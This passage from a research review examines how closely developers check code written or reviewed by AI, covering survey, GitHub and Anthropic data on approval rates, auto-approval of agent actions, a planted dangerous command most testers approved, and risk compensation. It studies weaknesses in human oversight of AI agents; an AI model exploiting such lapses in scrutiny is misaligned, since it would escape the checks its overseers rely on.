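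Projects also don't always use the AI reviewers they install. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 178 established GitHub projects that had set up one of 16 AI review tools, and found comments from the tool in only 112 of them (*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*). Developers also differ in how often they act on the comments. At Beko, they marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as resolved, but in the 300 open-source projects covered by *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), they adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions. Developers who find most of an AI's suggestions useless have good reason to keep checking the code themselves.

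In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests written by coding agents. Projects merged 45% of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. People may prefer to comment on pull requests that are worth merging, so the difference doesn't show that human attention improved the code.

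The same study cites a report that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. The report comes from Qodo, which develops the tool that Beko's bot was based on. Without a comparable figure from before AI review was switched on, the 80% can't show what AI review changed. At Beko, pull requests averaged 0.31 human comments before the bot arrived, so at least 69% had none even then.

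### What developers reported in 2026

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large multinational software company how AI had changed their reviewing. They interviewed 24 people, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code and received usable answers from 2,590, though not everyone saw every question.

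At the company, 93% of those surveyed had seen a review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI in their own reviewing. Most (78%) said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. AI had also made reviews faster according to 68%, and slower according to 11%.

More than half of them (54%) also said that the AI's comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. If these are largely the same people, complacency in the strict sense does not describe them well, because they know that the AI misses things. They may be relying on it anyway because they lack the time or energy to do more.

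Worry is weak evidence about behaviour, because conscientious people may worry most and others may not notice that they have become less careful. Most developers (89%) said they had checked whether a comment from the AI was valid or relevant, and only 4% said they mostly ignored the comments. But developers can check what the AI flagged without searching for what it missed. And 57% said they had used the comments to understand the pull request or decide where to look, so some knowingly let the comments guide their attention.

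AI review did not seem to relieve work pressure. Developers who used it or saw more of it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests, and those who had used it themselves reported slightly more. The interviews suggest that developers were overloaded before they turned to AI review. One developer wrote a review agent after realising that reviewing alone could fill an eight-hour day.

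### From lines of code to design and intent

71% of respondents agreed that since AI began writing code, they had focused more on higher-level concerns, such as whether a change is well designed and what it is meant to achieve, while 14% disagreed. Similarly, 56% agreed that they now spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

Newman and colleagues give two main reasons for this shift. An AI that reliably catches misleading names, missing tests and simple bugs leaves a person free to think about the design. The volume of code also forces people to stop reading line by line, whether or not they trust the AI with the details. One interviewee said he now reviewed more pull requests only at the top level and had to choose what to focus on.

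AI also makes it easy to build a design and see whether it works, so authors discuss designs with colleagues less before they submit the code, and the reviewer may be the first person to question the idea. Some authors cannot explain code that an AI wrote for them, so the reviewer has to work out what it is for.

The shift may also have drawbacks. Developers agreed, by 62% to 19%, that reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor the author. They were divided (43% to 38%) on whether it had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the codebase. One interviewee was reluctant to let his review agent run by itself because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

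### Loafing, division of labour or overload?

If reviewers do look less closely at the code, there are at least three possible explanations. They may be loafing because the AI has also checked it. They may have left the details to the AI and moved their effort to the design. Or their pull requests may be so many and so large that they would skim them even without the AI reviewer.

At the surveyed company, overload is the best-supported explanation. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 60% of developers said pull requests were too large more often, while 13% said less often. Keeping up was harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Developers also reported feeling pressure to review faster more often (42%, against 13% who said less often) and doing a less thorough review than they wanted more often (47% against 19%). The answers are self-reported and the response rate was only 9%, but all four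 results lean in the same direction. Newman and colleagues also describe research on a mid-sized company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review rose just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review.

Many developers describe a division of labour, which would be useful if the AI is good at details and people are good at design. The survey shows that reviewers think more about design, but it cannot show that they now find more design flaws. If 54% of them are right about how often the AI misses important issues, a person still needs to check some of the details they have stopped checking.

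Loafing is a plausible explanation but has the least direct support. The drop in comments in Beko's Project 2 is consistent with loafing, and the results for the planted problems in the 2024 experiment may be too, but both have other good explanations.

The explanations can also be true together. When the queue is long, each minute spent reviewing one pull request delays another. Under the checking rule in the previous section, that delay makes it reasonable to search less after the AI. So a developer may rely on an AI reviewer when overloaded, even if they would double-check it on a quiet day.

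Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, separate some of these causes in a theory based on practitioners' blog posts and online discussions. In their account, a heavier load makes people review less deeply and reduces their motivation, while AI assistance can make the same person more effective or remove the human review altogether. They developed the theory because pull request records could not settle such questions. Equally defensible analyses of their own GitHub data led to opposite conclusions.

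### Why comment counts cannot tell them apart

Suppose a typical pull request has ten problems, and a careful human reviewer finds five and comments on each. After the team adds an AI reviewer, the human writes only two comments. Any of the three explanations could account for the whole drop.

| | Problems left for the reviewer | Share the reviewer finds | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI reviewer | 10 | 50% | 5 |
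| The reviewer searches less because the AI has checked | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| The author first fixes six problems that the AI found | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| The reviewer has time to read only 4 in 10 pull requests | 10 | 20% on average | 2 |

Comments have also become a poor record of what a person did. In the survey, 23% of developers who answered had let AI post comments automatically without editing them, and 13% had manually posted AI comments without changing them. A developer who does this could appear to comment more while reading less. Other comments give instructions instead of reporting findings. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about a third of human comments on agent-written pull requests were attempts to steer an agent or bot. Adopting an AI reviewer can also change which pull requests people submit, as *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance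 Burden?* (2026) found with GitHub's Copilot reviewer.

A better measure is the share of the remaining problems that the reviewer finds. In the table, it stays at 50% when the author has fixed problems in advance and drops to 20% in the other two cases. Researchers can calculate it only if they know what the problems are, so they would have to plant both coding errors and design flaws that the AI misses. If reviewers have divided the work with the AI, they should find fewer coding errors but at least as many design flaws as they would without it.

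To separate loafing from overload, researchers would have to vary the workload independently of whether reviewers can see the AI's comments. If reviewers are overloaded, they should miss more problems when the queue is long, whether or not they can see the comments, while loafing should make them miss more when the comments are visible, even if the queue is short.

If the comments make people miss more defects, eye tracking could help show whether people searched less or were drawn to the flagged lines. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used it to study how thoroughly people read code labelled as AI-written. A loafing reviewer should look at less of the code overall, while one following the comments may look at just as much but in different places. As with the circuit boards, though, people can look at a defect without noticing it.

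*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) records whether a person or an AI commented first on each pull request and who followed. Someone who comments before the AI cannot have read its findings, so comparing the two orders within a team would help show whether people look less closely after an AI has commented. This only works if people don't choose to go first on the pull requests they care about most.

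### What developers think would help

Newman and colleagues asked developers which measures, apart from using AI to review, had been most helpful. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own code before submitting it, by hand or with an AI tool. Of those who answered, 41% had used this measure or seen it used, and 27% placed it among their two most helpful. The next most popular were telling reviewers more about what the author intended (26%) and writing down unwritten knowledge about the codebase (19%), which AI tools can then use too. Others wanted managers to reward reviewing (16%), or wanted authors to finish a pull request before asking for a review (15%).

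Most of these measures would reduce the load on reviewers or make the code easier to understand, so they should help if the main problem is overload. To improve the AI's comments, more than half of the developers had run several AI reviewers or several passes on one pull request, or had given the AI instructions specific to their team. The researchers did not test whether any of this led to better reviews. Developers offered no helpful strategy for overreliance.

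Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers should see the AI's comments only after submitting their own. A team could still run an AI review before a person looks at the code if the code's author ran it privately and fixed what it found, and reviewers then read the improved code without seeing the AI's comments. Reviewers would then be blinded to the first check, and in the experiments with human partners, blinded second checkers showed no sign of reducing their effort.

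## How carefully do people review work that AI agents produce?

When a coding agent writes a pull request, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code. In a large collection of agent-written pull requests, most had no recorded review. But within the same projects, people commented on about the same share of agents' work as of humans' work. People who keep reviewing agents' code approve more of it over time, and reviewers of AI projects now leave fewer comments per line than in 2024, even on code with no sign of AI use. People may have become less careful, but better agents and larger pull requests could produce the same trends. The clearest evidence that people become less careful comes from a test in which they approved an agent's commands one at a time.

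### Who looks at agents' pull requests?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had comments only from AI reviewers, so people had commented on 16% of the total.

More people may have read the code than the figures include, because the researchers counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody had commented on it, even if a maintainer had read every line and approved the change.

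The figures also depend on which agent wrote the code. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) analysed almost the same collection and found that developers merged 28% of the pull requests within a minute. The share was 43% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.1% for GitHub's Copilot. That difference seems too large to come from trust alone. Many Codex users may have read the code in Codex, or decided not to read it, before they opened a pull request and merged it themselves. If none of the pull requests merged within a minute had a comment, they would make up nearly half of those without a review.

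A fairer comparison uses only projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests.

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| At least one human comment | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people (share of those reviewed) | 8% | 25% |
| Reviewed only by AI (share of those reviewed) | 58% | 53% |
| Human comments per 100 pull requests, without commands to agents or bots | 43 | 74 |

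Agents' work was slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's work, and people took part in reviewing both about equally often. But they rarely reviewed agents' work without an AI also taking part. This difference may mean little, because a review by a human could be counted as a mixed human and AI review if the agent replied to the reviewer.

A better reason for concern is that people wrote about 40% fewer comments per pull request on agents' work than on people's work, not counting commands such as a request to rerun the tests. They may have read agents' work less closely, or they may have told the agent to fix a bug when they would have left a comment for a human author. The researchers also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

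Reviewers say their effort depends on more than who wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents did not reject AI-written pull requests as a category, but they were more willing to review one if it was limited in scope, explained its purpose, came with evidence beyond passing automated tests, and had someone who would take responsibility for it after the merge. If they behave as they say, average review rates combine pull requests they read closely with others they put aside.

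### Why do reviewers approve more over time?

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during about seven months of 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half. Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers came to approve more often and 28% less often. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, the rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 43% in the last tenth.

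The researchers also expected the reviewers' comments to get worse. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the wording was, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether the comments asked a question or proposed an action. None of the four measures declined consistently across 10,104 comments, and the average length stayed at about 18 words.

That is only weak evidence that people remained careful, because it covers only the comments they wrote. A reviewer who starts skipping half the files can still write good comments on the other half. A separate analysis of the comments' meaning found that individual reviewers' comments changed over time, but not in a common direction. The changes could as easily come from reviewers moving to a different part of a project as from reviewers becoming less careful.

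The rise in approvals has at least three possible explanations. Suppose 40 of every 100 changes are sound, and a reviewer at first approves 28 of the sound ones and 3 of the flawed ones. The table shows three ways approvals could then rise from 31 to 37.

| | Sound changes in 100 | Sound changes approved | Flawed changes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 28 | 3 | 31 |
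| The reviewer becomes less careful | 40 | 28 | 9 | 37 |
| The agent improves | 49 | 34 | 3 | 37 |
| The reviewer recognises sound changes better | 40 | 34 | 3 | 37 |

The approval rate is the same in all three cases, and the written comments could be just as good in each. Only a less careful reviewer lets more flawed changes through. If the agent had improved, a quicker review could be sensible under the checking rule.

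Yu and colleagues found that approval of human-written pull requests did not rise similarly over the same months in overlapping projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. Approvals were also more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, which is some evidence against steady improvement in the agents as the explanation.

But a team can get better work from the same agent by learning which tasks to give it and how to describe them. That improvement would depend on the team's experience rather than the date. Yu and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that the code improved. They say the cleanest test would be defect rates after merging, which their dataset does not record. In the invented example, the share of approved changes with a flaw would rise from 10% to 24% if the reviewer became careless, and fall to about 8% in the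 other two cases.

### Fewer comments on each line

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were widely used, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only merged pull requests and treated one as reviewed if a person other than the author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks. A formal review on GitHub can be an approval without a comment, which helps to explain why these review rates are so much higher than those in the larger GitHub collection.

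The figures below leave out accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any quarter. The sizes and the comments per pull request are calculated from the study's published totals.

| | Early 2024, no AI detected | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Average lines changed per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
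| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with detected AI use than of other pull requests. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors (78% for both kinds in June 2026), so it probably comes from a few projects with very many pull requests.

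Comments per line fell by more than half even where the researchers detected no AI. This is mostly because pull requests became 65% larger, though the number of comments on each one also fell by 24%. Some of the extra lines may need little discussion, since the count includes generated files and code copied from elsewhere. Still, a reviewer has to read much more code to be as thorough as before.

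Reviewers also have more code to review. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Across all projects, people wrote about 37,500 comments on the pull requests created in June 2026, compared with about 18,000 a month in early 2024, although the later data cover more than twice as many projects. This looks more like people spreading their attention over too much code than giving up on review.

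Some of the code without detected AI use was probably written by AI. The researchers looked for traces such as an agent's signature on a change, and some tools leave none by default. They found AI use in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026 but call this a minimum. The apparent fall in comments on human-written code may therefore be partly a fall in comments on unlabelled AI code. AI reviewers may also have removed some problems before a person looked.

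The accounts with the most pull requests had the lowest review rates. Across the 42 accounts that passed the threshold of 300 pull requests, people reviewed 49% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in projects that were active throughout the study, the rate fell only to 44%, so most of the drop came from changes in the mix of projects in the data. The researchers chose these accounts by volume and did not establish how much of the accounts' code an AI had written.

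Bodkin and colleagues think the fall in comments per line suggests reduced attention, and they propose that auditors test whether developers understand the code they are responsible for. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One person's account can't show how common this is, but a count of comments could easily miss such a change.

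### Longer conversations about agents' code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found longer discussions on agent-written code than on human-written code, which may make people seem more careful with agents' code. The study counted comments in threads that a person had started about particular lines. The 6,519 threads on agent-written code averaged about 1.97 comments, and the 116,874 on human-written code averaged 1.76. Rahman and colleagues cite this as human reviewers engaging in 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code, but the study measured only the number of comments in these threads.

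The difference is only a fifth of a comment per thread, and the count includes replies from the agent that wrote the code. An agent replied in about two-thirds of the threads on agents' code, so people wrote at most about 1.3 of the 1.97 comments. People wrote almost all the comments on human-written code, but some came from the person who wrote the code. The averages therefore don't show whether reviewers wrote more or fewer comments on agents' code.

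A long thread can also be a sign of frustration. In one 16-turn thread, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do it, then explained that it couldn't create pull requests. The reviewer spent the extra time on this exchange rather than on reading the code.

People sought to understand the code in 31% of the threads they started on human-written code, but in only 17% of those on agents' code. They made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness more often on agents' code (33%) than on human-written code (12%). Reviewers may care less about an agent's reasons, or may expect less useful answers from it than from a colleague.

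Threads can also be longer on average even if people review less overall, because a pull request that nobody comments on has no threads and so doesn't lower the average thread length.

### Approving an agent's actions in advance

Some people also decide how closely to supervise an agent while it is still working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long required users by default to approve each action, such as running a command, but they could also let it act without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

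Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching the agent and stepping in. But the interruptions don't show that they watched closely, because users who turn off approval requests have to interrupt actions they could otherwise have refused. Anthropic also notes that some users may just have been adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. And people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may stop using it before they become experienced.

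Leaving more to the agent can be a sign of skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI to classify about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about five agent actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. Sessions also succeeded more often when the user had more expertise. Experts may give clearer instructions and be able to judge the result without following every step.

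People also seem to be selective about what they examine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A 97% approval rate does not show that users were careless if nearly all the actions were safe. As with approved pull requests, researchers need to know how many bad actions people approved.

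In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one approval request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Better agent performance cannot explain this drop, because the command was dangerous whenever it appeared.

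The test probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. Unless the researchers chose the moment for the dangerous command at random, people who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to see it late, in which case the decline within a session would come partly from differences between people. The high overall approval rate still shows that a person can approve an action without properly considering it.

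## Do people take less care when they expect an AI to catch their mistakes?

A person can also work first and have a machine check the result, as when an AI reviewer reads a developer's pull request before any colleague does. If the developer tests her code less because she expects the AI to find her bugs, that is risk compensation: taking less care because a safeguard has made mistakes less serious. Research on driving suggests that people compensate for some safeguards, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit. There is much less evidence on automated checkers. Tennis officials did not make more mistakes overall once a camera system could overturn their calls. After software maintainers adopted an AI reviewer, people sent them more pull requests for a short time, and smaller ones, but that doesn't show that contributors took less care over their code.

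### Safer cars and riskier driving

The best-known claim about risk compensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied the car safety rules that the United States introduced in the 1960s. The rules required seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate how many people would have died without the rules (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). He found that the rules had not reduced the death rate, and that more of the harm now fell on pedestrians. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) concluded that drivers had probably begun to take more risks.

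In his model, drivers trade safety against speed and excitement. If a crash is less likely to kill them, driving fast is less dangerous, so they drive faster. The model predicts the direction of the change but not its size, so drivers may give up a little of the added safety or all of it. In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund called this "using up" the additional safety.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. If so, a safeguard would make no lasting difference unless it changed the target. The usual example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, but accident rates were back at their old level about a year later. Wilde argued that drivers felt in more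 danger and took extra care until they got used to the change. But people could take extra care in unfamiliar conditions without having a fixed target. As Vrolix notes, critics object that Wilde did not explain how to measure the target, which makes the theory hard to test.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl report a better test in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. Munich taxi drivers were randomly assigned to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more near-collisions.

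Because the drivers did not choose their brakes, the difference in driving is good evidence of risk compensation. The evidence that they cancelled the whole benefit is weaker, since a study can miss a modest reduction in accidents. Taxi drivers also earn more by arriving sooner, so they had more reason than most people to drive faster when they had better brakes.

Most later work on car safety supports a partial offset. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited research showing that seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Vrolix describes two further studies. Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and found that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose somewhat, but far too little to cancel out the lives saved in cars. Evans and Graham studied American seat-belt laws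 and found that deaths in cars fell by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. They rejected Wilde's theory, but also found some increase in deaths among other road users.

People seem to compensate more for some safeguards than for others. In Vrolix's description of Hedlund's framework, they compensate only if they notice the safeguard, it affects them, they have something to gain and they are free to change what they do. An AI reviewer meets all these conditions, so some compensation is plausible. Its comments appear on every pull request, pull request authors can save time by testing less, and usually nobody sees how much they tested.

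The drop in care may also be concentrated in a minority of people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used national data from Israel and found that safety systems were associated with more speeding tickets only when there were also parking tickets. This is a correlation, but it suggests that people who already tend to break rules may compensate most for the added safety by taking more risks.

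### What a mistake costs the person who makes it

Suppose a mistake in a report costs its writer *L* if it reaches the reader, and *k* in rework if a checker catches it first. If the checker catches a share *s* of mistakes, the expected cost of each one is:

(1 − *s*) × *L* + *s* × *k*

If *L* is 100, *k* is 10 and *s* is 0.8, each mistake causes the writer a loss of 100 without a checker. With one, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. She therefore has less reason to take care, because avoiding a mistake spares her an expected loss of 28 instead of 100.

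The finished report may still improve. Only one mistake in five gets past the checker, so she would have to make more than five times as many mistakes for the report to end up with more than it would have without the checker.

Whether she would depends on how much rereading helps. Suppose her draft has 20 mistakes, and each minute of rereading costs her 20 and removes a tenth of the remaining mistakes. Without a checker, she should stop when two mistakes are left, because another minute would then save her 0.1 × 2 × 100 = 20, which is no more than it costs. With the checker, she should stop when about seven are left.

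| | Minutes of rereading | Mistakes left in her draft | Mistakes that escape | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 22 | 2 | 2 | 640 |
| Checker, but she rereads as before | 22 | 2 | 0.4 | 490 |
| Checker, and she adjusts | 10 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 400 |
| Checker with free corrections, and she adjusts | 7 | 10 | 2 | 330 |

The checker reduces the number of uncaught mistakes by 30%. A manager who assumed that the writer would stay as careful as before would expect a reduction of 80%. The writer takes most of the benefit as saved time, which is sensible if she alone bears the consequences of her mistakes.

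If corrections take her no effort, perhaps because the AI makes them automatically, she makes exactly five times as many mistakes and the checker's benefit to readers disappears. This is the complete offset that Wilde predicted, but it comes from weighing effort against mistakes rather than from a target level of risk. It assumes that each minute of rereading removes the same share of the remaining mistakes. If later minutes removed a smaller share, stopping early would add fewer mistakes, and the offset would be smaller.

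She can do worse than that if she overestimates the checker. If she thinks it catches 95% of mistakes, she will value each mistake at 14.5 and stop rereading with about 14 left. If it catches only 80%, about 2.8 mistakes will get through, more than if she had no checker.

A checker can also make people more careful. Suppose a mistake that reaches readers harms the writer by 5 units, because readers rarely trace it back to her, while a caught mistake harms her by 10 because her colleagues see it. A checker that catches 80% of mistakes then raises the average harm to her from each one from 5 to 9. In general, a checker gives people more reason to be careful whenever being caught is worse for them than getting away with the mistake.

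### Tennis officials and Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis provides a field test of whether people rely on an automated check to catch their mistakes. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a limited number of the officials' calls on whether a ball landed in or out. A camera system called Hawk-Eye then shows on a big screen where the ball landed. If the call was wrong, the officials are overruled in front of the crowd.

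*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye was already recording ball positions at some tournaments before challenges were allowed, so the researchers could identify wrong calls in both periods, including those nobody challenged.

For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, officials got about 14% of calls wrong before the change. Afterwards, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, adjusted for differences between matches and shots. That drop could be due to chance, but the data make an increase of more than about half a point unlikely. If the officials took less care, it did not make them noticeably less accurate on average.

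However, they began to make different mistakes. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate at which they wrongly called it in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. When it landed up to 20 mm inside, the rate at which they wrongly called it out fell by 4.1 percentage points. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye overturns it, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. A wrong "in" call is usually easier to correct. In the model, *k* is higher for a wrong "out" call, and officials seem to have become keener to avoid that mistake.

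The error rate on the hardest serves, those landing within 20 mm of the line, rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. But officials became more accurate on serves that landed 20 to 100 mm away. If they had simply stopped paying attention, they would probably have gotten more of these easier calls wrong too.

There are two reasons not to expect the same from developers with an AI reviewer. First, Hawk-Eye corrected only about 28% of wrong calls near the line, because players left many mistakes unchallenged. With the costs in the report example, a checker with that catch rate would reduce the cost of a mistake only from 100 to 75. Second, a public reversal may embarrass an official more than a mistake nobody challenges. An AI reviewer that catches most bugs and reports them privately to the author gives developers much more reason to relax.

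The comparison was also not randomised, and nearly all the matches without challenges were played before those with challenges. Still, the result agrees with the experiments on human double checks, in which first inspectors who knew a partner would inspect after them did not reduce their effort.

### Proofreading with a spelling checker

Writers had automated checkers long before developers had AI reviewers. Dennis Galletta and colleagues (2005) asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the software flagged, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it wrongly flagged.

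With the software on, the students corrected more of the flagged errors but also introduced errors into more of the correct passages. Among students with high scores on a verbal test, those using the software left about twice as many of the unflagged errors uncorrected as those without it. They did no better on these errors than students with low verbal scores, so the software seems to have removed their advantage.

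In early results from the first 33 students, those with high verbal scores had far more errors with the software than without it, according to CBS News. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported averages of 16 errors with the software and 5 without it. But these totals may include correct passages that students changed because the software told them to. Following bad advice is a different problem from failing to look for errors, so the results for unflagged errors are better evidence about care.

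Even those results are only indirect evidence of risk compensation, because the students had not written the letter and could see the software's marks while they worked. They were more like the circuit-board inspector, who searches after the robot, than an author who expects a check later. They may have read unmarked text less closely without being any more careless when writing their own.

A better experiment could work like older word processors, which checked spelling only when the writer had finished a draft and asked for it. Researchers could ask people to write a letter, tell half of them that software will correct it afterwards, and count the errors in the drafts before the software runs.

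### When an AI grades or advises

Newer experiments come closer to testing this, but none isolates the effect of expecting an AI to catch mistakes. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images. They told some workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would. Workers in both groups earned a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30%.

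| | Graded by a person | Graded by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's average score, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' average score, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The researchers had both ChatGPT and human graders score every caption, regardless of which one the worker expected to judge it. Among captions of equal length, both kinds of grader gave lower scores to those written for ChatGPT. The researchers conclude that workers produced more work, but of lower quality, when they expected an AI judge.

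That conclusion depends on the adjustment for length. Without it, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. Longer captions tended to score higher, and writing more may take effort, so adjusting for length could remove some of the care the researchers wanted to measure. The difference in time also disappeared once they took pasting into account. Workers may have pasted text from another AI because they thought ChatGPT would mind less than a person would.

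ChatGPT graded the captions but did not correct them. A bad caption reduced a worker's chance of a bonus equally whether a person or ChatGPT judged it, so risk compensation does not explain the result. Workers said they were happier to get a high score from a person than from ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). If people write less carefully for an AI that corrects their work, the reason may therefore be the lack of a human audience rather than the expectation that the AI will fix their mistakes. Comparing an AI that corrects work with one that only grades it would separate these causes.

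*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes another experiment, in which workers answered questions about images, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answers. Some knew that a human resources specialist would see how often they followed the AI. These workers followed it less than the others did and spent about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answer.

The other workers may have put less effort into their first answers because they expected the AI to help them afterwards. But the result is at most suggestive, because the increase was significant only at the 10% level and people may be more careful whenever they know that someone will look at their choices.

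### What happened when maintainers adopted Copilot's reviewer

If developers expect an AI reviewer to catch their mistakes, they may submit code sooner and in a rougher state. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* provides evidence on what people submit. GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. From March 2024 to February 2026, the researchers followed maintainers of open-source projects written mainly in Python, of whom 689 began using the reviewer and 1,902 did not.

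Maintainers adopted the reviewer in different months, so the researchers compared each group of adopters with maintainers who had not yet adopted it, over the same months. For example, if adopters went from 10 pull requests a month to 12 while the others went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect would be one extra request a month. This removes trends that affect everyone, such as the spread of coding agents.

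| After adoption | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests from people | +8% |
| Pull requests from bots | +5% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Lines added per human pull request | −14% |
| Files changed per human pull request | −34% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per human pull request | −16% |

These percentages are approximate because the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, which let them include months with a count of zero. An increase from one pull request to two counts as an increase from two to three, or 50% instead of 100%. The distortion is largest for bots, because a typical maintainer received very few pull requests from them. The real proportional increase in bot requests could be much larger than 5%.

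The 8% increase in human requests is also an average. People submitted many more pull requests in the first month after adoption, but the number then returned to its earlier level and eventually fell below that of the comparison group, while bot requests kept rising.

Curiosity about a new tool explains the brief surge better than reliance on the AI reviewer does. If authors had come to rely on it to catch their mistakes, the surge would probably have lasted, or even grown as they learned what it could catch. The maintainers may also have turned the reviewer on because they expected a busy month, such as the one before a new release. The staggered comparison can't rule this out, because maintainers chose when to adopt the reviewer.

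The 14% rise in comments is hard to interpret because the researchers do not say whether they counted Copilot's own comments. Suppose people wrote 100 comments on a set of pull requests before adoption, and the count rose to 114 afterward. If Copilot wrote 40 of those, people wrote 74, which is fewer than before. If the count excludes Copilot's comments, people wrote all 114. In either case, the count does not show how many mistakes the pull requests' authors made.

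Smaller pull requests may even be a sign of care, since reviewers often ask authors to split up large changes, and a small change is easier to test. But an author who relies on the AI might also submit small, unfinished pieces to get quick feedback. Some of the reduction may not be real, because the analysis covers every month for every maintainer. If months without human pull requests counted as zero lines, the later fall in human requests would lower the average size even if no individual request got smaller.

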